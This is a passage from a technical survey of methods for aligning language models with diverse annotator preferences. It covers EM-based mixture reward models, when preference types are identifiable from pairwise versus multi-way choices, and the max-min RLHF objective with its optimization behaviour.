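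Shashidhar and colleagues tried a simpler procedure on 21 annotators from the same source. They learned a vector for each annotator, grouped the vectors into two clusters and trained a reward model on each cluster. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. The gain is at most 1.1 percentage points, and all three models do little better than random guessing.

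### One policy per type

EM-DPO, which Chidambaram and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, combines soft assignment with DPO. The E-step calculates $P_{ik}$ from the implicit rewards of the current policies $\pi_k$, and the M-step is ordinary DPO with each annotator's comparisons weighted by responsibility:

$$\pi_k\leftarrow\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_i\gamma_{ik}\sum_j\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{ij}^w\mid x_{ij})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{ij}^w\mid x_{ij})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{ij}^l\mid x_{ij})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{ij}^l\mid x_{ij})}\Big).$$

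The developer can train the $K$ policies separately, or together with some shared parameters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the resulting set to an election with several winners. A developer who can recognize a user's type may give that user the matching policy. For everyone else, Chidambaram and colleagues merge the set into one policy by minimizing the largest regret.

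They argue that EM-DPO has better theoretical guarantees than hard clustering. Shirali and colleagues object that EM adds considerable complexity, lacks guarantees and can identify types only under further assumptions. I think both sides have a point. Soft assignment aims at the right quantity, but EM guarantees only that the likelihood will not fall, so it may not find the best fit.

The main test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion polls, with simulated annotators from the four countries described earlier. Each of 1,500 training annotators answered 32 questions by drawing from their country's poll results. For example, a Mexican annotator had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers. A second answer, drawn at random, became the rejected response.

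The researchers compared EM-DPO with plain DPO trained on all the data, with k-means clustering of the preferred texts, and with policies trained on the true country labels. They measured accuracy and reward margin. Accuracy is the share of held-out choices that the implicit reward ranks correctly. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, on average. Each cell below gives the margin and then the accuracy.

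| Method | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.61 / 68.1% | 1.14 / 73.2% | 1.19 / 75.4% | 1.19 / 75.4% |
| K-means, then DPO | 0.75 / 70.2% | 1.23 / 71.8% | 1.31 / 74.7% | 1.16 / 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 0.85 / 71.0% | 1.47 / 71.5% | 1.56 / 74.7% | 1.62 / 76.7% |
| True country labels | 0.73 / 70.3% | 1.30 / 74.0% | 1.23 / 73.8% | 1.18 / 77.9% |

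EM-DPO raised the average margin across countries from 1.03 to 1.38, but average accuracy only from 73.0% to 73.5%, so the policies became more confident without getting many more choices right. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points for Britain, the smallest group, but fell by 1.7 points for Indonesia, the next smallest. The settings list 256 evaluation examples, and even if each country had that many, the standard error of each country's accuracy would be nearly three points.

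The scoring also favours methods with several policies. For each country, Chidambaram and colleagues report the policy with the highest margin on that country's evaluation data, so EM-DPO gets several attempts to plain DPO's one. The same policy could be the best for every country. EM-DPO's margins even exceed those of policies trained on the true labels, which they take as a sign of further structure within countries. But longer training can also increase margins, and EM-DPO ran for five iterations.

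### Data without annotator identifiers

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit a mixture to data without identifiers by letting the weights depend on the prompt. A small network $f$ reads the prompt and outputs one weight per reward model, and the training loss is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{(x,y^w,y^l)}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^w)-r_k(x,y^l)\big).$$

They minimize this loss directly by gradient descent. This is similar to EM, because the gradient of the logarithm of a mixture is the average of the types' gradients weighted by their responsibilities. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) applies a form of EM to the same kind of model, with a hidden type for each comparison and mixture weights that depend on the prompt.

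Without annotator identifiers, the responsibility of type B in the worked example would stay at 0.37 for every choice of response 2, even if the same annotator made several of them. One binary choice per person may not be enough to identify the types, however many people take part, as Chidambaram and colleagues prove for a simple case.

The hidden types in *MiCRo* may be different standards of quality rather than groups of people. For two of their training sets, Shen and colleagues took responses that people had rated on several attributes, turned the ratings for each attribute into a separate set of comparisons, and pooled the sets. One annotator can hold several of these standards at the same time, so it would be wrong to read the weights of a mixture fitted to these data as shares of a population.

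A second stage uses a few more comparisons to adapt the weights to a particular user or instruction. The new weight on model $k$ is proportional to the old weight times $\exp(-\ell_k/\tau)$, where $\ell_k$ is the model's loss on the new comparison and a larger $\tau$ makes the weights change less. With $\tau=1$, this is the formula for a responsibility. A user with unusual preferences can benefit from this stage if the first stage has learned a reward model close to those preferences.

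### Starting points and collapsed types

EM needs initial reward models that differ. The published listing of EM-DPO starts with $K$ identical copies of the reference policy and equal weights. Taken literally, this would make every responsibility $1/K$ and give every policy the same data, so the copies would stay identical apart from random variation in training, and all would end up as the plain DPO policy. EM can therefore always stop at the pooled fit, however poorly it describes the annotators.

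In practice, Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this start by using k-means clustering for the first assignment. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to initialization and may converge to saddle points, and they suggest that the first guess could also come from annotators' demographics or a language model's judgements.

Random starts work less well for finding small types. If a developer initializes two reward models from two random annotators, as Park and colleagues do with policies, the annotators are of different types 32% of the time when the split is 80 to 20, and less than 10% of the time when the minority is 5%. With the four countries in GlobalOpinionQA, four random annotators would come from four different countries less than 8% of the time. Later rounds may still separate the types, but they start from models that mostly describe the majority.

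The usual remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. This takes far more compute for language models than for a small latent-class model. Chidambaram and colleagues report about 15 minutes for one DPO run on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, training four policies separately for five iterations takes about five hours per starting point.

A type can also collapse during training. Under hard assignment, a reward model that is not the best fit for any annotator's choices gets no data in the next M-step and stops learning. Under soft assignment, a type's responsibility for each annotator depends partly on its mixture weight, so a drop in the weight lowers its responsibilities in the next round, and the weight may shrink further.

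Shen and colleagues discourage collapse by adding a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality. Even if each choice identified its type with certainty, their penalty strength of 0.5 would turn a true split of 80 to 20 on every prompt into an estimate of about 71 to 29. The penalty helps to retain a small type, but it overstates that type's share and would also retain a type that doesn't exist.

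### How many types

The likelihood of the training data cannot be used to choose the number of types $K$, because the best achievable likelihood never falls when a type is added. The new type can always have the same reward model as an existing one. Chakraborty and colleagues used two types because they had simulated two groups. Chidambaram and colleagues tried several values of $K$ and compared accuracy and reward margins on validation data.

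Accuracy showed no trend as the number of types increased, and the margins either peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that. The researchers chose $K=4$ for both datasets. One dataset had four countries, but the other had three simulated personalities, so the procedure can select too many types. The procedure also used validation data from each true group. A developer who doesn't know the groups can only recruit a varied set of people and hope it includes every type.

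For a minority, choosing too few types is a more serious mistake than choosing too many. Suppose 95% of annotators split evenly over writing style, with one half picking the plainer response 70% of the time and the other half 30%. The remaining 5% are indifferent to style. On prompts about religion, both halves of the majority pick the secular response 80% of the time, and the minority picks it 20% of the time. If everyone makes many comparisons of both kinds, a two-type fit gains more log-likelihood by dividing the majority by style than by separating the minority, even though the minority's disagreement is sharper. The gains over the pooled fit are about 0.077 and 0.039, respectively, for each pair of comparisons (one on style and one on religion).

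The best two-type fit therefore splits the majority, and no choice of starting point would correct this. A max-min policy trained on the two reward models would balance one half of the majority against the other. The 5% would have no reward model of their own, so the policy could serve them worst of all without affecting the objective.

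## When comparisons can reveal the types

Expectation-maximization returns as many types as the developer asks for, whatever the data. Whether they can be the right types depends on identifiability. A mixture is identifiable if no different mixture would produce the same distribution of data. Swapping the names of two types, or adding a constant to all of one type's rewards for a prompt, does not make a mixture different. The definition assumes unlimited data and a perfect fitting algorithm, so if a mixture is not identifiable, neither more annotators nor a better algorithm can distinguish it from a different mixture that produces the same distribution.

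### Opposite types cancel out

Chidambaram and colleagues give a simple case in which identification fails. Half of the annotators have the reward function $r$ and the other half have $-r$. If the reward gap between two responses is $t$ for the first half, these annotators pick the first response with probability $\sigma(t)$ and the others pick it with probability $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$. The average is

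$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(t)+\tfrac12\,\big(1-\sigma(t)\big)=\tfrac12 .$$

Every comparison has a 50% chance of going either way, whatever $r$ is. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the data cannot show what the two types disagree about, or even that they disagree, no matter how many annotators there are, because indifferent annotators would produce the same distribution of data.

An unequal split can also hide the types. If 80% of annotators have reward $r$ and 20% have $-r$, the average probability is $0.8\,\sigma(t)+0.2\,(1-\sigma(t))$, which equals $0.6\,\sigma(t)+0.4\times\tfrac12$. A population in which 60% have reward $r$ and 40% choose at random would give the same average. A minority type with preferences exactly opposite to the majority's is therefore indistinguishable from careless annotators.

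Chidambaram and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that binary comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient" for learning diverse preferences, regardless of dataset size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types is generically identifiable from single comparisons over five or more items. "Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being exceptions. The paper gives an example of one exception, in which the two types are exact opposites.

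Four items are too few because they give fewer equations than unknowns. With $n$ items, each of the two types has $n-1$ free reward differences, and the mixture weight brings the total to $2n-1$ unknowns. The data give one probability, and so one equation, for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Four items therefore give seven unknowns and six equations, while five items give nine unknowns and ten equations. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite them as polynomials and use computer algebra to check that one particular mixture is the only solution to its own equations. They then prove that this check implies a unique solution for all but a negligible set of mixtures. They leave open the case of three or more types.

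The evidence for types is also weak when data are limited. In the two-type population from earlier sections, the only sign of types in single comparisons is an error of about one percentage point in the pooled fit. This error would reach two standard errors only after roughly 8,000 comparisons, divided equally among the three pairs of responses. If type B made up 5% of annotators instead of 20%, it would take about 28,000. Even then, the developer would know only that one reward function is not enough, because three probabilities cannot determine the five unknowns in a two-type model.

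### Choices among three or more responses

One way to reveal the types is to offer annotators more than two responses at once. Suppose half of the annotators value a response at 2, half value it at −2, and everyone values two alternatives at 0. In a comparison with either alternative, the divisive response wins half the time, as it would if all annotators were indifferent. Suppose annotators instead choose among all three, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each response's reward. The first half pick the divisive response 79% of the time and the second half 6%, for 43% overall. Indifferent annotators would pick it 33% of the time.

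The difference comes from the shape of the choice probabilities near a tie. Let $t$ be an annotator's reward for one response when all alternatives have a reward of 0, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over annotators. For small $t$, the share who pick that response is

$$\text{one alternative:}\quad \tfrac12+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[t]-\tfrac1{48}\,\mathbb{E}[t^3]+\dots$$

$$\text{two alternatives:}\quad \tfrac13+\tfrac29\,\mathbb{E}[t]+\tfrac1{27}\,\mathbb{E}[t^2]+\dots$$

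The first formula has only odd powers of $t$, which cancel when rewards are opposite. The second contains $t^2$, which is positive both for people who love the response and for people who hate it.

A theorem from econometrics generalizes this. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, study choices by people who weigh the options' features differently. In the version for preference data, an annotator's reward is $b^\top\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a known list of features and $b$ holds that annotator's weights. The theorem shows that the choice probabilities determine the whole distribution of $b$ across the population, without assuming a particular shape or number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem with four conditions.

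1. The moments of the distribution must not grow too fast (the Carleman condition). Any finite number of types satisfies this, so it demands nothing of the dataset.
2. The feature vectors must fill some region around zero. The dataset therefore needs responses that differ by small amounts in every direction, for example one that is slightly more religious but equally long and equally polite. Fox and colleagues need only this local variation, whereas related proofs require a feature that varies very widely. Still, a finite set of texts can only approximate it, and a value that language models hardly ever express leaves a direction empty.
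3. The weights must be independent of the features. The developer has to assign prompts and responses without regard to an annotator's type. A dataset in which people write their own prompts can easily violate this, since religious annotators may ask more about religion.
4. Each choice must be among at least three responses, and the record must keep them together. Suppose a developer splits the choices in the example above into pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. The divisive response wins 60% of its pairs, so a pooled fit would treat it as mildly popular, although half of the annotators dislike it.

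The theorem also requires features that are known in advance, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward models as an open question. The theorem recovers the distribution of rewards, so it is still hard to tell which type an annotator belongs to from a single choice. This matters less for a max-min policy, which requires each type's rewards but not the identities of its members.

### A test with opposite personalities

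Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators who each made one choice. They used MPI, a set of 990 phrases that each score −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. For instance, "Act wild and crazy" scores +1 on extraversion. The first personality likes openness and extraversion and dislikes neuroticism, with weights of 3, 2 and −2.5. The second has the opposite weights. The third likes conscientiousness and agreeableness, with weights of 2 each. The three make up 30%, 30% and 40% of annotators, so in pairwise data the first two cancel out and look like 60% of annotators choosing at random.

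The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that the best policy for each personality ranked correctly. "Binary" means annotators chose between two phrases, and "ternary" means they chose among three.

| Method | First | Second (opposite) | Sum of these two | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 104.4 | 66.6 |
| K-means, binary | 54.4 | 54.7 | 109.1 | 58.4 |
| K-means, ternary | 56.0 | 56.2 | 112.2 | 59.1 |
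| EM-DPO, binary | 51.5 | 55.0 | 106.5 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, ternary | 58.4 | 58.4 | 116.8 | 63.4 |
| True labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 153.3 | 71.0 |

The sum is the most useful column because a single policy that agrees with the first personality about a pair of phrases must disagree with the second, so its two expected accuracies add up to 100%. Plain DPO trains a single policy and scored 104.4%, and the excess over 100% gives an idea of the noise. EM-DPO did little better with binary choices but reached 116.8% with ternary choices. The ternary result supports the theory, but it is only about a third of the way from 100% to the 153.3% possible with true labels.

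Some of the improvement may be unrelated to identifiability, because a choice among three phrases shows that the winner beat two others and so carries more information than a choice between two. K-means also improved slightly with ternary choices. A fairer test would have given the binary methods more annotators.

Among the methods that did not use true labels, plain DPO was the most accurate for the third personality, the largest group. The other two groups' preferences cancel out in the pooled data, so plain DPO trains the policy almost entirely for the third. Accuracy for that group was about eight points lower with k-means. With EM-DPO it was only 1.5 to 3.2 points lower, a difference that could be noise.

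### Several comparisons from each annotator

The other way to reveal the types is to ask the same people more than once, since people with firm preferences repeat their choices more often than people who pick at random. In the two-type population, about 20 annotators who each compared responses 1 and 2 twice would be enough for the correlation between their first and second choices to reach two standard errors. If type B were only 5% of the population, it would take about 90, still far fewer than the thousands that single comparisons required.

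Chidambaram and colleagues consider a more demanding goal, which is to learn one annotator's reward function from that person's choices alone. With $d$ features, each comparison gives one equation,

$$b^\top\big(\psi(x,y)-\psi(x,y')\big)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the annotator's probability of preferring $y$. There is exactly one solution for $b$ if the comparisons include $d$ linearly independent differences in features. The comparisons therefore have to be varied, because a thousand pairs that differ only in length all constrain the same single weight. Llama 3 8B represents a text by 4,096 numbers, so a linear reward on top of it would need at least 4,096 comparisons per person. In practice it would need more, because a real annotator supplies a choice and not the probability $p$.

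They take this as a reason to prefer ternary choices. The requirement applies to people studied in isolation, but annotators of one type share a reward function, so they can supply the equations together. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Oh and Shah (2014) that needs only a few comparisons from the same person, along with some further conditions on the mixture, and another approach that needs at least three.

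The total number of comparisons needed from a type still depends on the dimension. If a type has 20 annotators who make ten comparisons each, they supply 200 equations for those 4,096 weights. The developer then has to rely on assumptions, such as that a few features learned from everybody's comparisons are enough to describe this type too. Estimates for a type with many annotators depend much less on such assumptions.

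### How many types a ranking can reveal

Annotators can also rank several responses. The usual model, Plackett–Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. With two responses, it is the Bradley–Terry model.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that complete rankings of $m$ fixed alternatives can fail to identify the types whenever the number of types $k$ is at least $(m+1)/2$. Two types are always identifiable from rankings of four or more alternatives, but not always from rankings of three.

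The proof uses types that all care about the same single alternative and are indifferent among the others. Only the position of that alternative in a person's ranking is informative, so the probabilities of its $m$ possible positions describe each type completely. If there are $2k$ different types and $2k>m$, their lists of probabilities must be linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of the lists is zero, with weights that are not all zero. Moving the terms with negative weights to the other side gives two different mixtures that predict the same rankings. Zhao and colleagues show how to choose the types so that each side has exactly $k$ of them.

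These failures may be rare. With $m \geq 6$ alternatives, mixtures of up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2\rfloor!$ types are generically identifiable, which allows two types for six alternatives, six for eight and 24 for ten. The risk is greater when rankings are short. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of an Irish election that found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates. Neither of their positive results covers this case, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

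In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider the problem for language models. In their example, half of the annotators rank four responses in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other half in the order 2, 1, 4, 3. If each annotator ranks only three of the responses, the data would look the same if the two orders were 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2, 1, 3, 4. Nobody's ranking includes both disputed pairs, so the developer cannot tell whether the people who put 1 above 2 also put 3 above 4.

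Their remedy is to lengthen the rankings with extra responses that the base language model generates for each prompt. The developer places these, in no particular order, below the responses that the annotator ranked. MoPLEx then fits a Plackett–Luce mixture by EM. To save computation, it scores a few responses exactly and estimates the other scores from gradients. Li and colleagues checked the placement with trained ranking models, which scored 81% of the generated responses below the existing ones.

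However, this cannot solve the identification problem. The developer adds the same kind of tail to every ranking, regardless of who made it, so two populations with the same short rankings will also have the same long ones. Li and colleagues prove that the lengthened model is identifiable, but their proof relies on the probabilities of rankings with a generated response at the top, and no annotator ever gave such a ranking.

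The limit may also be less severe than it looks. Zhao and colleagues consider a single set of alternatives with unrestricted rewards, whereas a reward model connects the rewards of responses to many prompts. This connection lets Fox and colleagues recover any number of types from choices among only three options.

MoPLEx nevertheless performed well in experiments. On UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks four responses by four criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, it matched 70.9% of held-out rankings to the right criterion. The methods of Chakraborty, Chidambaram, Shen and their colleagues matched about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MoPLEx also ordered 75.0% of pairs of responses correctly, compared with 59.3% for EM-DPO. The generated responses explain only part of this lead, since accuracy was 70.7% without them. A version with a single ranking model and no types reached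 65.5%, so much of the advantage over EM-DPO cannot come from better identification of types.

The second dataset, PERSONA, contains pairwise choices by twelve simulated demographic profiles. MoPLEx assigned 57.1% of single choices to the right profile, which is surprisingly high. A choice between two responses has only two outcomes, so for any pair a method can name at most two of the twelve profiles. If the profiles are equally common and the pairs contain no information about them, no method can be right more than a sixth of the time. Either a couple of profiles dominate the data or, more likely, the prompts and responses indicate the profile. The latter would violate the third condition of the theorem by Fox and colleagues.

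### Datasets with few labels per annotator

For public datasets, the format of the records can matter more than their number. Pairwise data without annotator identifiers are the least useful. They may reveal two types in principle, but only through tiny deviations from a pooled fit, and a minority with opposite preferences looks like noise. Community Alignment is more suitable, even when an annotator appears only once, because each choice is among four responses. Ratings like those in PRISM can also provide rankings when someone has rated three or more responses to the same prompt. In both cases, the developer should fit the whole choice or ranking instead of converting it to pairs.

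A developer collecting new data has to divide a budget between more annotators and more comparisons from each. With 1,000 comparisons, collecting one from each of 1,000 people would not reveal opposite types. Collecting 100 from each of ten people would describe those ten well, but there is a 60% chance that none of them belongs to a type with 5% of the population. Collecting two from each of 500 people would include about 25 members of that type and show whether their choices are consistent, if the types disagree on the prompts.

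## Choosing a policy by the max-min rule

Suppose a developer has fitted a reward model for every type and trusts all of them. The developer still needs one policy for everybody, because most users arrive without a type label. Users of different types prefer different responses, so the developer also needs a rule for combining the types' expected rewards into a single objective.

### An egalitarian objective

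The max-min objective is to choose the policy whose lowest expected reward across types is highest, net of the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\min_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_k(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big\}.$$

The penalty is the same for every type, so it makes no difference whether it stands inside or outside the minimum.

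Chakraborty and colleagues take this objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Under this rule, for which they cite Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. John Rawls gave the best-known defence of a similar principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that people who did not know their position in society would choose the institutions that are best for the least advantaged. His argument concerns a society's basic institutions and goods such as income and opportunity, so it does not automatically apply to a chatbot's replies.

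The max-min objective protects the worst-off type, whereas Sen's version of the rule protects the worst-off individual. A type with 1% of the annotators therefore counts as much as a type with 80%. But the objective doesn't separately protect someone whose preferences differ from those of their assigned type.

The objective has nevertheless become a standard one. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) calls MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for treating diverse preferences fairly.

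### Why the solution is a weighted sum

A max-min policy is an ordinary RLHF policy for a particular weighted sum of the types' rewards. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, and Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) prove an equivalent result in *MPO*.

The lowest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average, since the way to make an average small is to put all the weight on the lowest number. Let $w_1,\dots,w_K$ be weights that are never negative and sum to one. The objective then becomes

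$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over prompts as well as responses. This is a game between a developer who picks the policy and an adversary who picks the weights.

For a fixed policy, the expression is linear in the weights. For fixed weights, it is concave in the policy, because the expected rewards are linear in $\pi$ and the KL divergence is convex. If the developer can assign any probabilities to the responses, a minimax theorem by Maurice Sion says that the order of the two choices does not matter. We can therefore let the adversary choose the weights first:

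$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_k w_k r_k\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The inner problem now has a single reward function, $\sum_k w_kr_k$, so its solution is the familiar one:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big).$$

The best value for given weights is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log Z_w(x)$. We then find the weights that minimize it, which is much easier because the function is convex and has only $K$ variables.

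The slope of this function with respect to $w_k$ is type $k$'s expected reward under $\pi_w$. At the minimum, all types with positive weight must have the same expected reward, because otherwise moving weight from a better-off type to a worse-off one would lower the function. A type with zero weight must do at least as well as those with positive weight.

The mixture weights $\eta_k$ do not appear in this derivation, so the number of annotators in a type has no direct effect on the policy. The weights $w_k$ depend on how the types' preferences conflict, on the reference policy, and on $\beta$. A type receives weight only if the policy would otherwise leave it worst-off. The weights $w_k$ also depend on the zero point of each type's rewards, which comparisons cannot determine.

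### The two-type population

In the two-type population, the types' rewards mirror each other, so the max-min weights are equal. Weighting the rewards by each type's share of annotators gives a different policy.

| Weights on A and B | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Value to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (type A alone) | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 1.67 | 0.68 | 1.46 |
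| 0.8 and 0.2 (by size) | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.52 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (max-min) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.20 |

Moving from size weights to max-min weights lowers type A's reward by about 0.30 and raises type B's by about 0.34. Because type A has four times as many annotators, the average reward per annotator falls from 1.40 to 1.23, which matters to anyone who favours weighting by size. The max-min row would be the same whether type B had 1% or 99% of the annotators.

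The weights are equal in this example because it is symmetric, but they can differ in other cases. Suppose the reference policy favours type A and gives the three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The max-min weights are then about 0.05 for type A and 0.95 for type B, and each type's expected reward is 1.25. Type B gets nearly all the weight because the policy has to move away from a reference policy that favours type A.

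With the same reference policy and $\beta=2$, the penalty is too strong for training to close the gap. Type B gets all the weight and still ends up with 0.99, compared with 1.43 for type A. The optimal weights are guaranteed to equalize expected rewards only across groups with positive weight, although Son and colleagues describe them as equalizing expected rewards across groups.

### Fairness over many answers

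Without the third response, which both types find acceptable, the max-min policy under the uniform reference policy becomes a coin toss between the other two. Each type has an expected reward of 1.0, but each reader gets either their type's favourite reply, with a reward of 2, or the other type's favourite, with a reward of 0. The policy treats the types equally over many answers, but half of the people who ask about a loss get the reply they wanted least.

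The max-min rule can choose a coin toss even when a compromise exists. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) discusses a problem with two objectives and three actions. One action is worth 3 for the first objective and 0 for the second, another is worth 0 and 3, and the third, the compromise, is worth 1 for each. Without any penalty, tossing a coin between the first two actions gives each objective 1.5 on average, so the rule never chooses the compromise.

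They use this example to show that knowing the right weights may not be enough to find the right policy. With equal weights, both extreme actions have a weighted reward of 1.5, and so does any mixture of them. A standard algorithm could therefore return the policy that always takes the first action, which gives the second objective zero reward. To prevent this, they add a reward for the policy's entropy, with coefficient $\alpha$. Each extreme action then has probability $1/(2+e^{-1/(2\alpha)})$, which approaches one half as $\alpha$ shrinks. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same effect because it makes the best policy unique for any given weights.

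The expected reward also averages over prompts. A max-min policy may therefore favour type A on prompts about religion and type B on prompts about politics, as long as the totals balance. A developer who wants balance on every prompt needs an objective with separate weights for each prompt.

The method by Son and colleagues applies the max-min rule while the model is writing. At each step, the reference model proposes several continuations, and trained value functions estimate the reward that each will eventually earn on each objective. The algorithm finds the max-min weights for these candidates and keeps the one with the highest weighted value. It needs no further training of the language model, and in tests with up to ten objectives it achieved higher worst-case rewards than the baselines. However, the objectives were qualities such as helpfulness and safety rather than types of people.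 Choosing the top candidate also removes the randomness that the proof relies on. If both extreme actions in the example by Park, Byeon and colleagues were among the candidates, the algorithm would pick one of them and leave the other objective with no reward.

A stricter rule would score each response by its reward for the type that likes it least. In the two-type population, the scores are 0, 0 and 1.5, and the resulting policy gives response 3 a probability of 0.69. Each type's expected reward rises to 1.35, but the policy moves much further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 0.27 instead of 0.03. Without response 3, both remaining responses score 0, and the policy again gives each a probability of 0.5.

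### The MaxMin-RLHF loop

Chakraborty and colleagues do not solve for the weights. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Estimate every type's expected reward under the current policy.
2. Find the type with the lowest one.
3. Take a PPO step that raises that type's reward, minus the KL penalty.

Near the solution, a step for type A makes type B worst-off, so the next step goes to type B. If the steps are small, the share of steps each type receives approaches its weight $w_k$, so the loop finds the weights implicitly, but larger steps make it overshoot.

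A simplified update shows how much the step size matters. Suppose each step moves the policy's log-probabilities a fraction of the way towards the best policy for the currently worst-off type alone. In the two-type population, the updates eventually alternate between two policies, one favouring each type.

| Fraction moved per step | Lowest expected reward in the cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 |
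| 0.1 | 1.20 |
| Exact max-min policy | 1.23 |

The untrained reference policy gives each type 1.17, so the two larger step sizes leave the worst-off type with less than it had before training.

Sampling noise adds to the problem because the types are nearly tied around the solution, so small errors in the estimated rewards decide which type gets the next step. Mukherjee and colleagues give the first bound on how much data the max-min objective requires. The number of samples needed beyond ordinary RLHF grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between types in the entropy of their individually optimal policies. In the two-type population, these policies mirror each other, so $\Delta$ is zero and the bound is infinite, even though the max-min policy is easy to calculate. This makes the bound more useful as a warning that the objective can need a lot of data than as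 an estimate of how much.

A common remedy is to keep a weight for every type and change the weights gradually. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced such an algorithm for training classifiers that must work well for every group in a dataset. An earlier method had picked the worst group at each iteration. The paper describes the gradual update as "important for stability and obtaining convergence guarantees". For expected rewards, the multiplicative version of this update is

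$$w_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{w_k\,e^{-s\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k]}}{\sum_l w_l\,e^{-s\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_l]}},$$

where $s$ is a step size. Types with low rewards gain weight, and the policy trains on the weighted sum. If the two-type population starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, $s$ is 1, and the developer finds the best policy after each update, the weight on type A goes from 0.80 to 0.68, 0.59, 0.54 and 0.52. It approaches one half without overshooting.

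In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared hard selection with smooth weights in experiments on opinion surveys. Each group scores the model's answers locally and shares only the scores, not its preference data. The method keeps a running average of each group's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. Srewa et al. warn that training only on the lowest-scoring group discards the other groups' rewards and may stall once that group improves.

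On a task where models predicted how people in different countries answered survey questions, smooth weights gave a higher average score and a higher minimum than the hard rule. This was true for all three models, which had between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. The hard rule is meant to raise the minimum, so its lower minimum suggests that it has an optimization problem, and that its lower average is not simply a tradeoff for protecting the worst-off group.

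The results for demographic groups in the United States were less consistent. When the smallest model predicted answer distributions, the hard rule gave the higher average (0.823 compared with 0.780). When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the answers, the hard rule gave a slightly higher minimum (0.294 compared with 0.285) but a much lower average (0.434 compared with 0.499). The experiment is not an exact test of the MaxMin-RLHF loop, because Srewa and colleagues combine the groups' rewards separately for each answer.

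Their smooth weights also have a drawback. They depend on how far behind a group currently is, so a group that needs four times another's weight has to stay about 0.14 behind it. The multiplicative update avoids this because a type keeps gaining weight relative to another as long as it remains behind.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply multiplicative weights to DPO, so they need neither reward models nor PPO. Their method, GRPO, is unrelated to the better-known GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one relative to the others' mean and standard deviation. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that this scoring can favour dominant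 preferences.

The robust method minimizes the largest DPO loss of any group:

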